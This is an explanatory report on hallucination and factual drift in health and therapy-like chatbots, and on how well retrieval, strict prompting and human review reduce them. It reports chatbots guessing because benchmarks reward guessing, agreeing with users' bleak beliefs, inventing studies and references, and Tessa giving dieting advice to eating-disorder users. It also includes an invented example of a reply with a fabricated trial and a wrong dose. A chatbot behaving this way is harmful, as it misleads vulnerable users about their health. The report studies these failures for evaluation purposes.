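# Hallucination and factual drift in health coaching and therapy-like chatbots, and how well retrieval, strict prompting and human review reduce them

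## What these chatbots do and what counts as an error

Health coaching and therapy-like chatbots are programs that converse with people about their health, habits or state of mind. Many now run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to write fluent replies to almost any message. They answer at any hour, and a busy service may send far more replies in a day than its staff could read. Some of those replies contain statements that are false or that the service's own material doesn't support.

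Health coaches give people information and help them reach their own health goals, such as sleeping better, changing their diet, exercising more or living with a chronic illness. *Think FAST* (Neary, Fulton and colleagues, 2025) treats coaching as a discipline in its own right that relies on open-ended questions, active listening and motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons for change. The paper's chatbot, Coach Iris, supports patients in weight-loss programmes through a smartphone app.

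Therapy-like chatbots support users with low mood, anxiety, grief or loneliness. They reflect back what the user has written and may lead the user through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine and revise unhelpful thoughts. They are called "therapy-like" because no licensed therapist conducts the conversation. This support overlaps with health coaching. For example, a user who asks a sleep-coaching chatbot about waking at three in the morning may go on to write about a divorce.

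Older chatbots followed scripts in which staff wrote every sentence in advance and a set of rules chose which one to send. Such a program can choose the wrong sentence or repeat a factual error in the script, but it cannot send a sentence that nobody wrote. A language model composes each reply during the conversation. This allows open-ended conversation, but nobody approves the words before the user sees them unless the service adds a check. The developer steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages.

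### Why language models produce plausible falsehoods

A language model first learns to predict which words are likely to come next in a text, a stage called pretraining. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the model's output is a plausible continuation, not a verified fact that it has looked up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

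The argument compares writing with a simpler task, sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. A model that writes only valid statements has in effect solved the sorting task, so writing is at least as hard as sorting. Mathematically, the model's rate of erroneous output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, on a test set that is half valid statements and half errors. This bound is approximate because it leaves out two corrections. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the second when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, as they tend to after pretraining.

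A model can't reliably sort valid statements from invalid ones when there is no pattern to learn. Spelling patterns recur throughout the training text, but a private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. For arbitrary facts like these, the theory implies that the model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

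Developers then refine the model into an assistant, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues compare the remaining errors to a student's guesses in an exam. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, where the chatbot says it cannot answer. A guess can therefore raise the score but can't lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstention and one gave partial credit.

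A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. It then added a safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61%, while the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. The other three models also gave fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the safeguard, but a coaching service should probably want it, since a user whose question about a dose goes unanswered has to call a pharmacist, while a wrong answer may have much worse consequences.

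Later work adds to this account. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but does not separate them by experiment. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that models also make errors when they have the relevant knowledge. They described a scientist in terms that fitted two candidates, then added a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ran from 2.5% to 37% across 2,925 questions and eight model set-ups. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts alone, but followed a more familiar association when answering the full question. In their everyday example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be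 there. A sleep-coaching chatbot could fail in the same way if the typical pattern of insomnia outweighs an unusual entry in the user's diary, even with the diary in the prompt.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes how training chatbots on human ratings makes them more likely to agree with users, because raters prefer replies that agree with them. This matters most in therapy-like conversations, where a user may state a bleak belief as fact and an agreeable reply confirms it.

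Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable, and much of the disagreement is about definitions. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, presents a proof that, for any language model, one can construct a set of correct answers that the model will fail to match on at least one question. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know". Both claims can hold because the proof allows only one correct output per question and so counts an abstention as a failure.

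### Hallucination, faithfulness and factual drift

In this report, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the sources it should have used. A statement is faithful if the documents or user data given to the model support it, whether or not it is true.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses Sherlock Holmes to show how definitions of hallucination differ between fields. A model is given a passage that says Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but those who study general question answering would not, because it is true.

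Suppose a coaching service's approved leaflets never mention alcohol, and its chatbot tells a user that evening drinks disturb sleep later in the night. That is true but unsupported by the leaflets. If a misprint in a leaflet turns a dose of 2 mg into 20 mg and the chatbot repeats it, the answer is supported but false, and possibly harmful. Checking the answers against the leaflets would catch only the remark about alcohol, while a doctor reading them without the leaflets would catch only the wrong dose.

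Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who measures hallucination should state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The last choice is hard to make in coaching. If a user's diary records six hours of sleep but the user writes "I hardly slept", it is not obvious which one the chatbot should rely on.

Factual drift occurs when a chatbot's content moves away from its approved sources or its earlier correct answers. It can happen over a long conversation or after a change to the system, such as a new underlying model. A reviewer can detect drift only by comparing a reply with the approved text or the earlier answer.

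### A worked example: one exchange about poor sleep

In this invented example, a user of a sleep-coaching app has kept a diary for a week, which shows early waking on two nights. The service's leaflets give the dose of melatonin, a hormone some people take as a sleep aid, as 2 mg. On Monday the user asks what to do when they can't sleep. The chatbot answers correctly, in line with the leaflets, that they should get up after about twenty minutes, do something quiet in dim light, and go back to bed when sleepy.

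On Thursday the user writes that they were awake at 3 a.m. again and asks about melatonin. The chatbot's reply is warm and well written. It sympathises with the user about dreading bedtime and notes that the diary shows early waking on five of the past seven nights. It cites a 2021 trial in which melatonin cured early waking in most of 1,400 office workers, and recommends 20 mg. It says that if this fails, the user should stay in bed with eyes closed for as long as it takes to fall asleep.

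| Statement in the reply | What exposes the error | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| A 2021 trial of 1,400 office workers | A literature search, which finds no such trial | Invented study |
| A dose of 20 mg | The leaflet, which gives 2 mg | Wrong dose, against the approved source |
| Early waking on five nights | The diary, which shows two | False claim about the user's own data |
| The user dreads bedtime | The user's messages, which mention no dread | Invented feeling |
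| Stay in bed for as long as it takes | Monday's answer and the leaflets | Factual drift |

A sleep specialist who saw only Thursday's reply could catch the dose and the advice to stay in bed, and might look up the trial. The specialist would probably accept the other two statements, because five bad nights and a dread of bedtime are ordinary in someone who sleeps poorly. The user would recognise the invented dread at once but is badly placed to question the dose. The definition includes unsupported statements to cover cases like this dread, which the user may in fact feel but which the chatbot had no grounds to report.

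### Three remedies and four forms of human review

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents, the knowledge base, for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to base its answer on. Strict prompting uses the system prompt to instruct the model to use only approved content and to abstain when that content doesn't cover the question. It is often used alongside guardrails, which are rules or filters that block defined kinds of input or reply. In human review, people read what the chatbot writes.

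None of these removes the causes described above. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that a model trained to guess may still guess when a search finds nothing useful.

Human review can mean four different arrangements. In the first, review before sending, a person approves, edits or discards each draft. Only this arrangement can reliably keep an error from the user, but someone must read every reply and the user has to wait. Its weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

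A service can instead let replies go out at once and have people read all of them later. Such full review afterwards cannot prevent an error, but it allows a correction and, if the readers are good, something close to a complete count. (Full review, without further qualification, means that people read every reply, before or after it reaches the user.)

Reviewing only flagged replies takes less work than reviewing every reply. People read just the replies picked out by a filter, a user's complaint or an automated judge, which is a language model that grades or flags another model's replies. How well review works with an automated judge depends on the judge's sensitivity (the share of real errors it catches) and specificity (the share of sound replies it correctly passes). If its sensitivity is 80%, one error in five never reaches a human reader.

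In a spot-check, people read only a sample of the replies. If the sample is random, they can use it to estimate how common errors are, but errors in the unread replies go uncorrected.

Real services mix these forms. At Coach Iris, trained reviewers rate conversations as acceptable or unacceptable for fidelity to coaching practice, accuracy, safety and tone. The team also screens all patient messages for signs of clinical risk and alerts the patient's healthcare provider when it finds them. Neary and colleagues describe evaluating every conversation as resource-intensive. They recommend regularly reviewing random samples and have begun training a model to flag risky conversations. They use the term "spot-check" differently, for a senior evaluator's second look at colleagues' ratings. They had not yet measured how often their reviewers agree.

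### Why error rates from different studies do not compare

In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, 4 contain a false statement, 10 contain a true statement that the sources do not support, 6 are abstentions and 80 are sound. A study that counts only false statements would report a hallucination rate of 4%. One that counts both false and unsupported statements would report 14%, and one that counts every failure to give the right answer, including abstentions, would report 10%.

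The choice of what to count as an error has an even larger effect on how well a remedy appears to work. Suppose a stricter system prompt turns three of the four false replies into abstentions and changes nothing else. Hallucination drops by 75% if only false replies count, by 21% if unsupported statements count too, and not at all if abstentions also count as failures. Liu and colleagues raise this kind of problem when they ask what a claimed 40% reduction in hallucinations actually measures.

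Published studies define hallucination differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of them defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so. In healthcare, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) also found no agreed definition, and concluded that this makes it hard to estimate how common hallucinations are or how well remedies work. Only 5 of the 21 sources in that review were empirical studies.

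Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but they define "extrinsic" differently. In research on summaries, according to Liu and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that cannot be confirmed from the source, though it may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use the term for a statement that contradicts the training data or external reality.

The number of errors also depends on the unit a study counts. Thursday's reply about melatonin can count as one bad reply or as five bad statements. If a study rates whole conversations, the reply is part of one bad conversation, and Monday's good advice is not counted. None of these totals distinguishes the tenfold dose from the miscounted nights.

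## Case reports and audits of chatbots in public use

Case reports trace actual or potential harm to a person back to what the chatbot wrote. They show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it came about, but not how often it happens, since nobody counts the similar conversations that ended well. In an audit, researchers collect and grade a known number of answers, so they can calculate a failure rate, but it holds only for the questions in the audit.

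### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he had hallucinations and growing paranoia, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide, which was used in many remedies for insomnia and anxiety in the early twentieth century, is related to chloride and had caused a falsely high result on the laboratory's chloride test.

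As he improved, the man explained that he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for health, and had found advice only about cutting down on sodium. He decided to cut out chloride instead, and for three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable, without medication, two weeks after he left.

His physicians never saw the conversation with ChatGPT, but from the dates they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read there that bromide can replace chloride, which they say was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. No record shows that the man's question mentioned food, so the headline of Live Science's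 *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* goes a little further than the evidence. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, referred Live Science to its terms, under which the service is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

If the man asked for something to put on his food and ChatGPT offered bromide, the reply was false and dangerous. If he asked a general question about chemistry, the reply may have been true and therefore not a hallucination, and a reviewer who checked each sentence for truth would have passed it. The physicians' complaint that a medical professional would presumably have asked what the substitute was for applies in both cases.

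### How Tessa left its script

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft designed its content as an interactive programme to prevent eating disorders, and the software company Cass ran it, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports. Its developers used a scripted chatbot because they thought AI wasn't ready for this group of users, Michigan Public (2023) reported.

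Cass changed Tessa in 2022 through what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade" that included an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could send sentences that none of its developers had written. Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. The two accounts could both be true if the contract allowed upgrades without separate notice.

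In May 2023 NEDA announced that Tessa would replace the staff of its telephone helpline. Less than a week later it took the chatbot offline (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*). Users had posted their conversations with Tessa on social media. They said it had told them to diet or cut calories even after they mentioned an eating disorder, according to The Daily Beast's *NEDA was unaware about chatbot's AI upgrade before it went rogue*. Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that* reports that Tessa recommended cutting up to 1,000 calories a day.

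In one user's account in the AI Incident Database, Tessa mixed old and new content. It advised the user to limit processed and sugary foods. When the user asked whether this would help with losing weight, it went back to describing Body Positive, the programme it was built to deliver. A reviewer who sampled only the second reply would have found nothing wrong.

Fitzsimmons-Craft designed Tessa's content, but she had to infer from another user's exchanges that the chatbot was generating advice that was not in the original programme. In WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*, she suggested that the cause was a bug or a feature that someone had switched on. NEDA confirmed an underlying problem but did not specify it, so the link between the 2022 upgrade and these replies is very likely but not documented.

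Tessa is a clear case of factual drift after a change to the system. Advice to eat less sugar is ordinary for the general public but can harm someone with an eating disorder, so comparing Tessa's replies with its script would have exposed the problem more reliably than fact-checking them. If the new feature was live by the end of 2022, at least five months passed before complaints ended the service. Any earlier test of the scripted programme was no longer evidence about the product people were using.

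### Five chatbots and questions meant to strain them

Tiller and colleagues (2026) asked each of five chatbots 50 questions in February 2025, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Their audit, *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 and was the source of the "one fifth highly problematic" headlines. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022.

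Two experts in each field graded the answers against criteria set in advance. They rated an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They also checked for false balance, where an answer gives scientific and unscientific claims similar standing, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. These criteria cover more than hallucination, because an answer containing only true sentences can still give a false impression of the evidence.

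Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. Open-ended questions drew much worse answers than closed ones and accounted for 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. This is discouraging for health coaching, where users ask many open-ended questions about food and exercise. The chatbots declined to answer only twice, and none produced a fully accurate list of references.

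The questions were deliberately difficult. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* gives two examples: whether 5G causes cancer, and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The second assumes the benefits exist, so a chatbot has to challenge that assumption to answer well. Tiller's team acknowledge that this approach may overstate how common problematic answers are in ordinary use.

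An audit that asks harder questions than most users do can find a much higher rate of bad answers than the chatbot gives in everyday use. Suppose that one user message in twenty is as hard as the audit's questions, and that the chatbot answers 20% of those badly and 1% of the rest. Its overall rate of bad answers is then about 2%, a tenth of the 20% that the audit would correctly report for its own questions.

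The measured error rate also depends on how severe an error must be to count. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites an audit by Draelos and colleagues of how four chatbots, including GPT-4o, answered patients' requests for medical advice. Depending on the chatbot, 22% to 43% of the answers were problematic, but only 5% to 13% were unsafe.

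### Where the figure of 24 percent comes from

In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues let users choose the questions. In autumn 2024 they ran a week-long competition at Pennsylvania State University in which 34 students and staff submitted 212 chatbot answers. Participants could ask about real or imagined complaints, writing as a patient or as a medical professional. Nine physicians divided the answers among themselves and rated the validity of each from 0 to 5.

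The team called an answer accurate if it scored 3 or more for validity, and 76.2% did. The "24 percent wrong" in news reports refers to the rest, which a physician rated below average for validity. An answer that scored 3 could still contain a false statement. Only one physician read each answer, so the study could not measure agreement between physicians. On a separate scale for harm, about a third of the answers scored 3 or higher, so some answers that passed for validity still worried the physician.

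Participants in the competition also had reason to look for extreme answers, because the organisers awarded prizes for the best-rated submissions and another $1,000 to the participant whose submissions received the highest harm ratings. The submissions are closer to everyday use than questions written by researchers, but they aren't a random sample of what people ask.

The average also combines models whose accuracy differed widely. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 140 of the answers, about two thirds, and 74% of them were accurate. Accuracy was 83% for ChatGPT-3.5, 85% for GPT-4o and 50% for a small Llama model that supplied only six answers. GPT-4o gave only 26 answers, four of which were not accurate, so its true error rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 34%.

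News items have repeated the results for these 212 answers and those of the *BMJ Open* audit, and a reader who took each item for a new study would think the evidence much broader and more recent than it is. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* announced the results for the 212 answers in June 2026, shortly before the team was due to present the paper at a conference, and KTVU's *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts* (2026) covered them the same month. In October, *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (Yesil, 2026) reported the same accuracy for the same four models in the present tense, two years after the competition. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) is a column that covers the same five chatbots as the *BMJ Open* audit and repeats its finding that a fifth of the answers were "highly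 problematic".

Penn State's release also says the error rate was roughly double that of human physicians. No physician answered the competition's questions, so that comparison must rest on other studies with different questions.

### Links to private clinics

A chatbot that searches the web can also pass on what a business says about its own product. Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities and classified the 5,025 links in the answers. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 23.4% of the links led to for-profit businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions, and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

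For-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. Yet in Tiller's audit, which also covered stem cells, Grok gave more highly problematic answers than would be expected by chance. The two studies may have used different versions of Grok. They also measured different things, and a chatbot can cite respectable sources and still give bad answers.

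Many of the stem cell businesses made unsupported claims about their treatments. About 17% of the for-profit links went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that nobody had asked about. The researchers believe these clinics wrote about stem cells only to appear in search results.

Snyder's team counted sources but did not count wrong answers. A chatbot might link to a clinic and still tell the user that the treatment is unproven. But if it accurately repeats the clinic's claims, its answer is faithful to the retrieved page and still misleading. Measuring how much unreliable pages change the answers requires controlled tests of retrieval.

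### How newer models score

All the models in the two large audits are old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI's main test of health answers is HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. About a third of its examples come from physicians who were trying to make models fail, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

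| Who wrote the answers | Score, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results. The site warns that this score is not comparable with the HealthBench scores Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

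The criteria reward clear communication, completeness, and advice to seek urgent care when needed, as well as accuracy. A reply with no false sentences can therefore lose a lot of points, and a score of 60 does not mean that 40% of the answers were false. Scores also depend on the mix of questions. LLM Reference lists the same GPT-5.6 Sol at only 33.1 on HealthBench Hard, another difficult set.

A test that specifically measures false content gives much lower numbers. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu* lists a "refuted rate" of 2.37 for GPT-5.2 at a high setting in February 2026, with another 2.78 uncertain. Other models had refuted rates of up to 5.73. These are probably percentages of individual statements, the usual unit in such tests. If so, and if errors are independent, a 20-statement reply from GPT-5.2 would have about a 38% chance of containing at least one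 refuted statement, though many of those errors may be trivial.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in real use, the share of health replies that its automated monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It does not give the share itself, so the fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so even one faulty reply in a thousand would mean a million or more faulty replies every week.

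Unlike the Penn State competition, the same publication compares the model with physicians on a shared set of health conversations. Physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses. The panel rated responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026 and available to free users, above those from the physicians. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context, the failure seen in the bromide case.

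GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that its hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, but this figure comes from a general test, not a test of health answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes HealthBench results. OpenAI revised those results less than three weeks after the release because it had configured the evaluation wrongly, so scores copied from the first version are out of date.

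Smaller audits of newer chatbots suggest the problem has shrunk but not gone away. In November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reported on four chatbots' answers about a wrist injury, 11 from each. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none, and no answer met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. Eleven answers are too few to show that a chatbot is reliable. A chatbot that makes a mistake in 20% of its answers would still give 11 without a mistake about 9% of the time.

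Invented references have been more persistent. In the rosacea comparison, from August 2026, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which limits how many it could invent but also how many a reader can check.

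## Comparisons of answers with and without retrieved documents

To measure what retrieval contributes, researchers put questions to a chatbot with a set of documents and to one without, then compare the answers. This works well if the documents are the only difference. In several of the studies below, the chatbot with documents also had different instructions, faced different questions or wrote much shorter answers, which may explain some of the improvement. Nearly all the studies in this section test single questions, not conversations.

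### How retrieval works and where errors enter

Before a RAG chatbot can answer questions, its developer splits the approved documents into passages. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) split about 360 pages of advice on recovering from surgery into passages of up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Neighbouring passages overlapped by 128 tokens to reduce the chance of breaking up a piece of advice. Splitting can still separate a statement from its conditions. If a sleep service's leaflet gives the dose of melatonin in one passage and a warning for people on blood thinners in another, the search may find the dose without the warning.

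A separate program, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The model also turns each user's question into a vector. It can fail to match everyday language with professional language, so that the vector for "I'm wide awake at three every night" is far from the vector for a leaflet on sleep maintenance insomnia.

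The search then scores the passages against the question. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Prabha's team combined similarity of meaning with a measure of shared keywords:

score = 0.4 × similarity of meaning + 0.6 × keyword overlap

Suppose a user asks how much melatonin to take. A general passage on sleep aids scores 0.9 for meaning and 0.2 for keywords, while the passage that gives the dose scores 0.6 and 0.5. With weights of 0.4 for meaning and 0.6 for keywords, the dose passage ranks first, by 0.54 to 0.48. Swapping the weights would put the general passage first, by 0.62 to 0.56. When Prabha's team tried other weights, a search that relied too much on keywords missed advice that used different words, and one that relied too much on meaning sometimes returned passages that were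 on topic but clinically less precise.

Unless the developer sets a minimum score, the search returns a fixed number of top-scoring passages, even if none answers the question. *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kelly, Noctor and colleagues, 2025) gives four as the usual default. Prabha's team compared 10, 20 and 30 passages and chose 20, because relevant instructions were occasionally missing with 10 and the passages were sometimes redundant or contradictory with 30.

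Finally, the program gives the model the passages, the user's question and the system prompt, and the model writes a reply. The model may still overlook the relevant passage, misread it or add something from its training, and the user usually can't tell from the wording which parts came from the documents.

### Sixty-two questions about cancer

*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025), a study from Japan's National Cancer Center, compares six chatbots, three using GPT-4 and three using GPT-3.5. One chatbot for each model searched the centre's Cancer Information Service, a website that medical professionals write and review. Another used top-ranking Google results, and the third had no documents.

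Each chatbot answered the same 62 questions once, in Japanese. The team based 31 questions on material from the official site and 31 on common concerns that the site doesn't cover, taken from the public forum Yahoo! Answers. They used a standard instruction telling the chatbot to use the supplied text and to say when it didn't know the answer. One reviewer classified the answers and took unclear cases to a physician with more than 20 years' experience in cancer information.

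The study's definition of hallucination covered invented names, false statements, and claims without evidence that could cause medical harm. For example, when asked which mushroom is most effective against cancer, three of the chatbots named turkey tail, which the reviewer classified as a hallucination. The reviewer put vague but fairly harmless replies in a separate category.

| Documents and model | Questions answered, of 62 | Hallucinations, as a share of all 62 | Hallucinations per answer, site covers the question | Hallucinations per answer, site doesn't cover it |
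|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official site, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 (0%) | 0 of 22 | No answers |
| Official site, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 (3%) | 2 of 30 | No answers |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 (13%) | 2 of 14 | 6 of 16 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 (23%) | 3 of 28 | 11 of 22 |
| None, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 (37%) | 12 of 31 | 11 of 31 |
| None, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 (40%) | 15 of 31 | 10 of 31 |

These counts add up to 72 hallucinations, but elsewhere the paper reports 76 without explaining the difference. It divides the 76 into 51 plainly false statements and 25 confident claims that lacked medical evidence.

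After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times as high with documents from Google as with documents from the official site, and 16.1 times as high with no documents. Both estimates are very uncertain, with plausible ranges of 1.2 to 17.5 for Google and 3.7 to 50 for no documents.

The questions that the site covers were a favourable test for retrieval, because the team wrote them from the site's own content. They probably resemble its passages more closely than a worried patient's message would.

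### Errors per question and errors per answer

Of the 31 questions that the official site didn't cover, the GPT-4 chatbot with Google results answered 16, and 6 of those answers contained a hallucination. Nishisako and colleagues report this as 19%, which is the share of all 31 questions, but it is 38% of the answers the chatbot gave. Without documents, GPT-4 answered all 31 questions and hallucinated in 11 answers, or 35%. Google results therefore nearly halved the number of hallucinated answers but did not lower the rate per answer.

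The chatbot's hallucinations fell from 11 without documents to 6 with Google results, and the whole drop came from the 15 questions it left unanswered. At the error rate it had without documents, the 16 answers it gave with Google results would have included between 5 and 6 hallucinations, about the same as the actual 6. GPT-3.5 left 9 questions unanswered with Google results and still hallucinated 11 times, compared with 10 without documents.

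These numbers are too small to show that Google results made the answers worse. A count of 6 in 16 is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 61%. The questions the chatbot answered may also have been harder or easier than those it did not answer.

Retrieval made the answers much better on the questions that the official site covered. Without documents, GPT-4 hallucinated on 12 of the 31 questions. If it had hallucinated at the same rate with the official site, 8 or 9 of its 22 answers would have contained hallucinations, but none did. So roughly 70% of the improvement came from better answers and the rest from declining to answer. With GPT-3.5, which answered 30 of the 31, almost all of the improvement came from better answers. The 22 answers without hallucinations are encouraging but too few to prove that the chatbot is safe.

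Across all 62 questions, GPT-4 produced 23 hallucinations without retrieval and none when it retrieved documents from the official site. By the same calculation, 14 or 15 of the 23 were eliminated because the model declined to answer, and the other 8 or 9 because it gave better answers.

A service can use the hallucination rate per question to estimate how many false replies it will send for a given number of messages. A user who has just received an answer needs the rate per answer, because refusals to other people don't make that answer more reliable. In one comparison of the three sources, Nishisako and colleagues report hallucinations on 2% of questions with the official site, 18% with Google and 39% with no documents. As shares of the answers given, the rates are 4%, 28% and 39%.

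Abstention can leave users without the information they need. The GPT-4 chatbot with the official site refused 40 of the 62 questions, including 9 that the site does answer. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the search or the way they stored the documents was at fault. Half the questions were deliberately outside the site's coverage, which inflates the refusal rate, but even if the site covered 90% of users' questions, this chatbot would still refuse more than a third of all questions. Some of those users would presumably then ask a chatbot with no documents. A refusal can direct people to someone who can help, such as a cancer support centre, but only 18 of the study's 116 refusals gave any additional information.

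### Surgery, supplements and prescriptions

Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, tested retrieval with patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Before a hip replacement, patients asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) questions through a physician, who typed them in, read out the replies and later corrected any errors. Twelve patients used ordinary ChatGPT and twelve used a version with the hospital's document of frequently asked questions.

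Physicians found hallucinations in 15 of the 39 answers ChatGPT gave without the document (38%) and in 5 of the 52 it gave with the document (10%). Four of those five answers were on subjects the document did not cover. ChatGPT had been instructed to draw only on the document, but this evidently did not always make it decline to answer.

The two groups differed in more than retrieval. The researchers assigned patients in order of arrival, not at random, and each group asked its own questions. Only the version with the document was instructed to keep to it. Its answers were also far shorter, averaging 91 words against 283, which left less room for mistakes. Per thousand words, there were about 1.1 hallucinated answers with the document and 1.4 without, a much smaller gap than in the rates per answer. This calculation somewhat understates the benefit of retrieval, because a long answer with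 three errors still counts once, but it suggests that brevity explains a good part of the result.

Two of the five errors that remained with the document were "alarming", the most serious grade, compared with one of the fifteen without it. In the paper's example of an alarming error, the answer called for X-raying a dislocated hip only after doctors had put it back in place, but the X-ray has to come first to rule out a fracture.

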